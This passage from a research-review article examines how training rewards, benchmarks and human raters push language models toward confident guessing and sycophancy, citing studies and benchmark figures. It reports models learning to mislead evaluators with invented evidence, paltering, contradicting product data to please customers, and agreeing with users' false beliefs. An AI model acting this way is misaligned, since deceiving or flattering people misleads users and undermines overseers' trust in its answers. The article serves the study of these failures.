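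This comes close to the reversal test, because the two copies began as the same model and differed only in what the training rewarded and in a tenth of the problems. False answers fell, and accuracy fell a little. Accuracy fell more when the researchers made half of the problems unanswerable, with another Qwen model's average dropping from about 55 percent to 45. A smaller model specialized in mathematics hardly learned to abstain until 30 percent of the problems were unanswerable.

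After training only on mathematics, the Qwen model also refused 99 percent of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge. But all five of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so we can't tell how many ordinary factual questions it would also have refused. The training data included problems that an OpenAI model had rewritten to be unanswerable, and a manual check found that about 13 percent of the rewrites had failed.

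Changing the reward is itself a fix for guessing. Researchers have since tried penalizing errors, as in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), and rewarding models for abstaining, as in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026).

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

In a broader study, *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) took 20 models that other groups had already trained and tested them on 20 sets of questions. The sets include more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential information, like a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram that doesn't include the dog's weight. A model counted as abstaining if it pointed out the gap or expressed uncertainty.

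Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, with the ordinary models they started from. On questions that they should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24 percent less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. However, both had learned to reason by imitating solutions written by other models, not by being rewarded themselves. Learning to reason in this way made the models abstain less, but the comparison doesn't show whether a reward for correct answers was ultimately responsible.

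Better evidence about the reward comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved as the model imitated sample replies and then learned from preferences between answers, but fell after the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This compares one model with itself, and the pattern also held for a larger version. Nobody reran the last stage with a different reward, though, so the result passes the reward test but not the reversal test.

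Letting a model think for longer didn't solve the problem. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one reasoning model's limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Results with OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it. Instructions describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, so training had not removed the ability altogether.

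The average reward for guessing at the start of training doesn't always predict what a model will learn to do. *Honesty Is a Race* describes a model that must say whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it has to supply an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. No test can confirm "correct", so the model is rewarded for wrongly giving that answer whenever the tests miss a bug. Two reward schemes that gave the same average reward at the start of training led to opposite behaviour by the end. One of them rewarded a failing input only if a checker confirmed it. The results probably differed because a model can earn more reward from a real check by getting better at the task, so the average rewards change as it learns.

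### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI saw a similar pattern in its own products. On 16 April 2025, it released o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, along with a system card comparing them with the earlier o1 (OpenAI, 2025). The tests included SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate |
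|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 36% | 48% |

The card doesn't give the denominator of its hallucination rate, but the figures make sense as shares of all questions. If so, o1 left 37 percent of the PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 only 8 percent. Answering more questions raised o3's accuracy 12 points above o1's, but it also raised its error rate by 17 points. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, o1 would outscore o3 on PersonQA by 31 points to 26.

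OpenAI attributed o4-mini's results to its size, since smaller models know less about the world. It said o3's results came from making more claims overall, both true and false, and that finding the cause would take more research. A reward for correct final answers would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between o1 and o3 that OpenAI hasn't described. Without a second o3 trained on a different reward, there is no way to separate their effects.

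### Results for late-2026 models

The most useful current comparison comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, equivalent to setting *L* to one. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and the current version has 3,000.

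The current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. We can use the published figures to estimate roughly how many questions Carbon and Fable each got right, got wrong and left unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or unanswered | Hallucination rate (of replies not correct) |
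|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Out of every hundred questions, Fable answers about nine more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly. Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. A student who will look everything up anyway might prefer Fable, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

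Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. It is not among the top three on net score, so it got at most about 48 percent of the questions right. The hallucination rate needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that never answered would have a rate of zero.

A very accurate model can also have a high hallucination rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the older version of the test, 57 percent. Its hallucination rate was 86 percent, against 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Money.it's Italian commentary *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. GPT-5.5 answered about 37 percent of all questions incorrectly.

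OpenAI publishes lower hallucination rates than Artificial Analysis, but it uses its own measure, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2 percent for that model and 12.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company changed these to 2 and 9.4 percent hours later.

### Do benchmarks force developers to reward guessing?

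A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that benchmarks are to blame. Developers choose their own training rewards and don't have to train on the scores they publish. Developers facing the same leaderboards have made different choices. When the AA-Omniscience benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that Anthropic led because its models hallucinated less, while OpenAI and xAI owed their positions mainly to accuracy.

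A developer can also change its choice later. xAI's Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64 percent on that test. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that its successor had a rate of 22 percent, a record low at the time, and scored six points higher than Grok 4 on the test maker's overall index. Leaderboards didn't prevent xAI from making whatever change lowered the rate.

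A developer could also score well on accuracy by training a cautious model and telling it to guess during tests, which is easier than training it to guess everywhere. Adding one sentence to the prompt was enough to make GPT-5-mini answer nearly every question and overtake o4-mini on accuracy. But this works only when the developer writes the prompt. Outside testers usually use their own, and a model that abstains by default will then lose points.

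So "force" is too strong a word, but Kalai and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. They claim that scores guide many small decisions during development, such as which data to use and which version of a model to keep. A team that tried the consistency check on Grok 4 would have seen accuracy fall by 13 points. It might have kept the check anyway, but it would have had to justify a lower headline score. This is a plausible account of how companies behave, but the experiment behind it measured models, not the decisions of the people who build them.

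If grading by right answers teaches models to guess, scores that penalize errors should discourage guessing, and there are some signs that they do. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by one point to take first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Under the index's weights, Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience were worth about two points more than Fable's, even though Carbon was less accurate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) suggested that the lowest hallucination score could become a significant selling point, and Google advertised a drop in unsupported claims. The timing is weak evidence, though, because Google may have wanted a more cautious model for its customers' sake.

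Training would still give models an incentive to guess even if leaderboards improved. Developers reward correct final answers in mathematics and programming largely because a program can easily check them, which would be true even without published rankings. Shi and colleagues' models learned to stop saying "I don't know" from the reward alone.

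## Do human raters prefer confident wrong answers?

A program can check the answer to a competition problem, but it can't reliably judge whether a summary of a lease is fair or a letter of condolence is good. For requests like these, developers often train models on people's choices between two answers. This training rewards accuracy when raters notice false statements and mark them down, but when they miss a false statement, it rewards whatever made that answer look good.

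### From choices to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. It gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability that raters choose answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If that probability is *p*, the difference is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is zero when raters are evenly split. Developers train a reward model to assign rewards that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The data show which answer a rater chose but not why, so the reward model learns the same thing from a rater who liked an answer's facts as from one who liked its tone.

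Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The penalty is β times the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

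π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). When β is small, the penalty is weak and a slight preference among raters can become a strong one in the model.

In an invented example, raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one, and check the claim 30 percent of the time. They choose the wrong answer 80 percent of the time when they don't check and 5 percent of the time when they do. The wrong answer then wins 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 5 = 57.5 percent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.575/0.425), or about 0.30. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by exp(3.02), or about 20. A model that gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time before training, and the correct one otherwise, would give the wrong one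 about 70 percent of the time afterward.

Actual training usually stops short of this optimum, and a reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so the factor of 20 is not a forecast. But the example shows how much the result depends on how often raters check the answers. If they checked 40 percent of the time, the two answers would tie. If they checked half the time, the wrong answer would win only 42.5 percent of comparisons, and training would divide its odds by 20 instead of multiplying them by 20.

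### Errors that raters miss

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides data on how often real raters catch false statements. Five models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions told them to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers sampled 300 of the answers and checked them carefully themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

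| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers and the most in the cautious ones, although the reverse was true. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' sample covered five styles, so each of their percentages rests on only about 60 answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing. Still, a gap of 22 points on assertive answers is unlikely to be due to chance.

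A separate group rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and these ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Better answers may also sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that the tone raised the ratings. The link also varied between models. At the same quality rating, answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than those from Meta's Llama 2 13B, so raters don't require an assertive tone.

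Earlier in the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the quality rating. Factual errors lowered it, but refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors take more work to spot than refusals, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other less about them. Raters may see little difference between an honest "I don't know" and a refusal.

### The penalty for hedging

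In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for a preference for confident language in four datasets where raters compared texts. They found a bias against doubt, but not in favour of certainty. Raters chose hedged texts 9 percent less often than plain ones and 8 percent less often than texts that expressed strong certainty. They also chose plain texts 9 percent more often than strongly certain ones.

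People can believe a false answer that makes no claim of certainty, because a plain statement already sounds confident. Zhou and colleagues designed a game in which 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI's reply, then decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on the reply nearly 90 percent of the time when it expressed certainty, and just as often when it began "The answer is". When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

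A reward model trained on the four datasets had a much stronger bias than the raters. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, strongly certain ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies means a typical plain reply would beat a typical hedged one more than 99 percent of the time. The choice of questions may explain part of this, since people expect a direct answer when they ask for a capital.

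The raters' penalty is also hard to interpret because the hedged texts may have been worse. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and their unhedged answers 40 percent. Someone who cared only about accuracy but couldn't check it would have good reason to prefer the unhedged answer. Researchers need to compare the same answer with and without the hedge to isolate the effect of the wording.

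### Reward models and stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran that comparison on reward models in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They made two copies of each answer and added a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy above the low-confidence one, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the researchers gave the worse answer a high confidence score and the better answer a low one, the models chose the worse answer far more often than before.

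Human raters may not be directly to blame for this bias. Leng and colleagues note that the usual preference datasets rarely contain confidence scores, so the reward models probably extended a pattern learned from ordinary prose to numbers that no rater had judged. They corrected the bias by further training a reward model to favour high confidence on the better answers and low confidence on the worse ones. The stated confidence of a small Llama model trained with the corrected rewards matched its accuracy more closely, and the model also gave more correct answers on a set of school maths problems.

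*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests the same weakness with hedged wording. Ideally, a reward model would rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a plain wrong one. All the reward models in the study scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer, as in the invented example, also reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a plain wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percent. An adjustment to the reward models reduced the bias, and they still favoured plain answers on questions where they could distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

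### Agreeing with the user

An answer can also please a rater by confirming what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, friendly or authoritative. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding the others constant. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, though authoritativeness had a larger one in some versions of the analysis. Raters also favored answers that GPT-4 judged more truthful.

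For a harder test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight difficulty levels by the probability Claude 2 gave that each was true. The easiest level included "climate change is a hoax", and the hardest included the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they told a model to deceive its reader with a persuasive answer endorsing it, and kept whichever of 4,096 attempts a reward model scored highest.

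The reward model behind Claude 2 chose false answers supporting a misconception over bare corrections, such as "I don't think that's right," 95 percent of the time. This probably reflects how unhelpful the bare corrections were more than how the reward model weighs truth. When the correction explained why the belief was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45 percent of the time.

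Crowdworkers, who weren't allowed to check facts, made 1,330 choices between the same persuasive answers and the explained corrections. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Very few real answers are as polished as the best of 4,096 attempts to deceive, so the test probably overstates how often raters fall for falsehoods. But the crowdworkers were judging someone else's belief, and a user who held that belief might have been easier to convince.

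Sharma and colleagues also used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. This made the chosen answers more truthful overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75 percent were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always picked a truthful answer if there was one.

### Newer data

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied the question again in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues analysed, Chatbot Arena contains votes by members of the public, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. An AI grader, which matched human judgments on about 92 percent of test items, scored how far each answer agreed with the user. The first three columns of figures in the table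 are percentages of all comparisons. The last column is calculated from them and excludes pairs in which both answers agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, where they differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | 59 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 59 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | 52 |

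A win rate of 59 percent is close to the 57.5 percent in the invented example, but many of these wins went to answers that were right to agree with the user. When the user had stated a correct fact, preferred answers were more agreeable than rejected ones by about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena and 3 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment it was −2, so raters there slightly favoured answers that disagreed.

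Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters like agreement. They also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues that found slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets. Training could still encourage sycophancy even when raters choose agreeing answers because they are correct. If most users in a dataset are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, including agreement with users who are wrong.

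### Two theoretical arguments

Some papers assume that raters are biased. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human feedback produces what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. DeVilling's reasoning is that feedback rewards fluent, satisfying answers and punishes "I don't know", but doesn't reward truth itself. The paper doesn't measure raters' behavior, and the claim that truth goes unrewarded is too strong. Sharma and colleagues found that truthfulness made an answer more likely to be preferred, and Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors slightly lowered an answer's rating.

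*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a learner that chooses between agreeing with a user and correcting them. The learner assumes that the approval rates for the two must add up to 100 percent. Suppose raters actually approve of 70 percent of corrections and 60 percent of agreeable answers. A learner that always agrees sees 60 percent approval, infers that corrections would get only 40 percent, and never tries one. In this model, honesty is the only stable outcome if raters approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreeable answers.

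This condition is stricter than the one in the Bradley-Terry calculation, which only requires honesty to score higher than agreement. The difference comes from the learner's mistaken assumption. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't have to make that assumption, and a developer can show the model both kinds of answer. Xu and colleagues ran experiments on how language models respond to rewards, not on what human raters prefer.

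### Are the ratings preferences at all?

All of this assumes that a rating reflects what the rater thinks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it often may not. In one dataset, one person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The user had written "Hello" and the model had offered to help. When a person rated two very similar items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of cases in that dataset and 36 percent in another, which asked people how harmful prompts were.

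Purely random ratings would weaken a bias without reversing it. If a fifth of the choices in the invented example were random, the wrong answer would win 56 percent of comparisons instead of 57.5, and training would multiply its odds by about 11 instead of 20. But the inconsistency in the second dataset was not purely random, because less consistent raters judged prompts to be less harmful. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues have not tested whether removing them would produce a better reward model.

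They accept that preferences are probably real and stable when one answer is clearly better than the other. This should be true of many factual questions, because they have a right answer that doesn't depend on the rater's mood. But a rater who doesn't know that answer and doesn't look it up again chooses based on whatever stands out, such as a confident tone.

### When raters do better

Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, but the workers still missed most of the errors in assertive answers. Lack of time may be part of the reason. The study paid £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven kinds of error, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. Raters who judged only overall quality earned half as much per pair, which implies less than a minute and a half at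 the same hourly rate. The study didn't vary the time available, so we can't tell how much more time would help.

Hosking and colleagues found that errors influenced overall ratings more when raters were first asked to look for specific errors than when they gave only a rating. A developer could therefore make raters penalize false statements more by asking about them first, though this works only for the errors that raters find. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, also changed people's preferences by influencing how capable they thought an AI agent was, although the task did not involve factual answers.

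The instructions given to raters may also help explain why the three datasets studied at Meta gave such different results. Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to choose the answer they would find more helpful if they had written the request, Chatbot Arena's voters chose whichever answer they liked, and Community Alignment was designed to study differences in values. The questions and models also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

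Expertise should matter most where a false answer is hardest to spot. In Sharma and colleagues' study, non-experts became less reliable on harder misconceptions. The researchers suggest combining the judgments of more people or giving raters help. Combining judgments works only if most raters are more likely than not to be right. In the invented example, each rater chooses the wrong answer 57.5 percent of the time, so a majority vote among five independent raters would choose it 64 percent of the time.

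Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and their ratings also depend on the instructions they are given. Claude 2's reward model picked fewer sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversation it was scoring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, and wrote scoring rules that either emphasized or played down each one. After 1,000 steps of training, a small Llama model trained with the rules that emphasized these values agreed with users inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with the opposite rules. When the values were picked at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

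## Do models become less truthful when trained to please?

Raters' preference for persuasive or agreeable errors matters only if training teaches models to make such errors. Several groups have tested this by comparing models before and after training them to win approval, sound warm or get a high grade. Most of the models became less truthful in some respect, though not always by giving more wrong answers. Some became more truthful.

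### More convincing but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small open models and had people judge their work before and after training. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who could program had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

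For the reading questions, the researchers tried a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and a specialized one based on people's judgments of similar answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the evaluators, who relied on two or three simple tests of their own in a pilot study.

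| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong answers that evaluators passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in how often it was right can't explain the increase. With the specialized reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become careless.

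Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but after training the inventions were more believable and the arguments had fewer internal contradictions. The programming model's code became harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their own tests. In one example, the model's program from before training passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, its program passed all of that evaluator's tests but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's.

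These models didn't give many more wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show a tradeoff in the sense used here. The reading model also had to pick one of two answers, so it couldn't abstain. But people got worse at catching the errors. As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correctness. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. The problem was therefore what the reward measured, not reinforcement learning itself.

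### Claims that drift from the evidence

A year later, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training for approval makes a model contradict information it has been given. In a simulated marketplace, an AI assistant helps a customer choose among three products. The assistant sees a table of product features, which may have gaps, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer wants a particular feature, and the researchers controlled the table's entry for that feature for the cheapest product.

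One study compared a small Llama 3 model before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the model claimed the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's table showed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| No information | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

These results pass the availability test. When the table had no information, the original model said the feature was unknown 62 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the trained model. When the product lacked the feature, the model's input contained the right answer.

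The trained model might have misread the table, so Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products. They took the probability it gave to a statement being true as its internal belief, *p*, and compared this with what it told the customer, *y*, which is 1 if it claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed that it was false. Their "Bullshit Index", after Frankfurt's term for indifference to truth, is

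index = 1 − |correlation between *p* and *y*|

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, the index is 0.01. If it affirms everything except the last, the index is 0.35. If it affirms the first and last and denies the others, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs and the index is 1. A consistent liar would score near 0, like an honest model, so telling them apart requires the sign of the correlation.

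After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs had changed less than its reports of them, which is some evidence that it still had the information. However, a model can answer a multiple-choice question differently from an open one for reasons unrelated to honesty, and the index can't distinguish those reasons from indifference to truth.

Satisfaction also rose, with more than 80 percent of replies receiving the top rating after training. Liang and colleagues report a 48 percent increase, which means the earlier share was about a third if they mean percentage points, or a little over half if they mean a relative increase. An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading language. The table gives the reported increases, in percent, for the marketplace, 100 assistant roles, and political questions.

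| Kind of language | Marketplace | Assistant roles | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric (fluent text without substance) | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim) | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering (true statements chosen to mislead) | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Paltering also became more harmful. Its estimated harm to the quality of the customer's final purchase nearly doubled, while the harm from unverified claims hardly changed.

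The figures for misleading language are less reliable than those for product features. People who labeled the same replies agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, although the AI judge matched the majority label 70 to 90 percent of the time. The increases outside the marketplace were much smaller. The marketplace is close to a worst case, because the customer rates the assistant but cannot check its claims. A shopper who discovered the missing feature a week later would probably give a lower rating.

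### Training for warmth

A model can also please users through its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer without changing their content, then fine-tuned each model to imitate the new replies. They used no reward model, so any loss of accuracy came from imitating a style rather than from optimizing a score.

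The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the task. The warm models had higher error rates on all four tasks, by 4.9 percentage points on trivia, 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on misconceptions and 8.6 on medicine. After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, the average increase was 7.43 points.

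The gap between warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| Message | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
| Question and admiration or deference | 5.24 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 |
| Question, a false belief and emotion | 12.1 |

In one example from the paper, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model explains that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that it is flat. Users' anger, happiness or closeness to the model did not significantly change the gap between the two models.

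The paper's abstract describes the increase in errors as 10 to 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 7.43. Ten points can't be a minimum, since the average increase was smaller than that on every task. The range better fits individual models in particular conditions. In the charts that break down results by model and type of message, the scale runs to 25 points for the Qwen model and about 6 for GPT-4o. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate", which correctly presents the top figure as a maximum. For a typical warm model, 7 points is a better estimate for plain questions and 12 for the harder cases.

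The paper's title also became more cautious. The 2025 preprint was called *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, whereas the *Nature* title is limited to the claim that such training "can" have these effects. In PsyPost's *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic*, Ibrahim said the lesson is that a reply's warmth is no sign of its reliability, not that "warmth is bad".

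### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether something other than warmth explained the extra errors. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

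In the most informative check, the researchers had the same replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral, then fine-tuned three of the larger models on them. These "cold" models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' to 13 below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. Instructing the models to be warm, without training them, also increased errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

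This is close to the reversal test, because the warm and cold models started out the same and learned from the same conversations. But the cold model wasn't neutral, and if a direct style improves accuracy, that improvement could have hidden some damage from the fine-tuning itself. The comparison therefore shows that tone affects errors, but not how many of the 7.43 points come from warmth.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original replies and once with warm versions. The table shows the change in score, averaged across the three models.

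| Test | Original replies (points) | Warm replies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 |
| Medical questions | −5.0 | −5.3 |

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a mismatch between the training data, which consisted of long conversations, and the tests, which consisted of single questions. When they trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, warmth made almost no difference. Even models trained on uniformly warm replies scored at most 3 points lower on trivia and misconceptions.

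Both studies may be right about the models they tested. The critics used small models and about ten times as many conversations, and in the original study only the smallest model lost general knowledge. The cold control used models with at least 32 billion parameters, and none declined much. Nobody has yet fine-tuned those larger models on the unaltered replies, which would show directly how much of the warm versions' decline was due to warmth.

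The critics' own results also contain some evidence that warmth can make models less honest. The critics used 125 test items to measure whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Training for uniform warmth on the examples that resembled the tests lowered all three models' honesty scores by 9 to 23 points. Training that used a warm tone only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, left every model more honest than uniform warmth did. With the conversation data, however, the warm models were more honest than those trained on the original replies. The critics also rewarded one model for empathy in a single reinforcement learning run, and its factual recall and honesty fell.

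Their prompting experiment suggests that some of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.2 percent of trivia questions correctly with a plain prompt and 62.0 percent when told to be warm throughout. Of the eight prompts they tried, the one that called for empathy with emotional content and directness with facts gave the best trivia score.

The critics also placed questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate messages. This lowered trivia scores by 4 points for both original models they tested, by 5 points for one warm version and by 1 point for the other. In this test, emotion did not consistently lower the warm models' scores more than the originals', but the test did not combine emotion with a false belief. The critique dates from October 2026, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

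### GPT-4 before and after post-training

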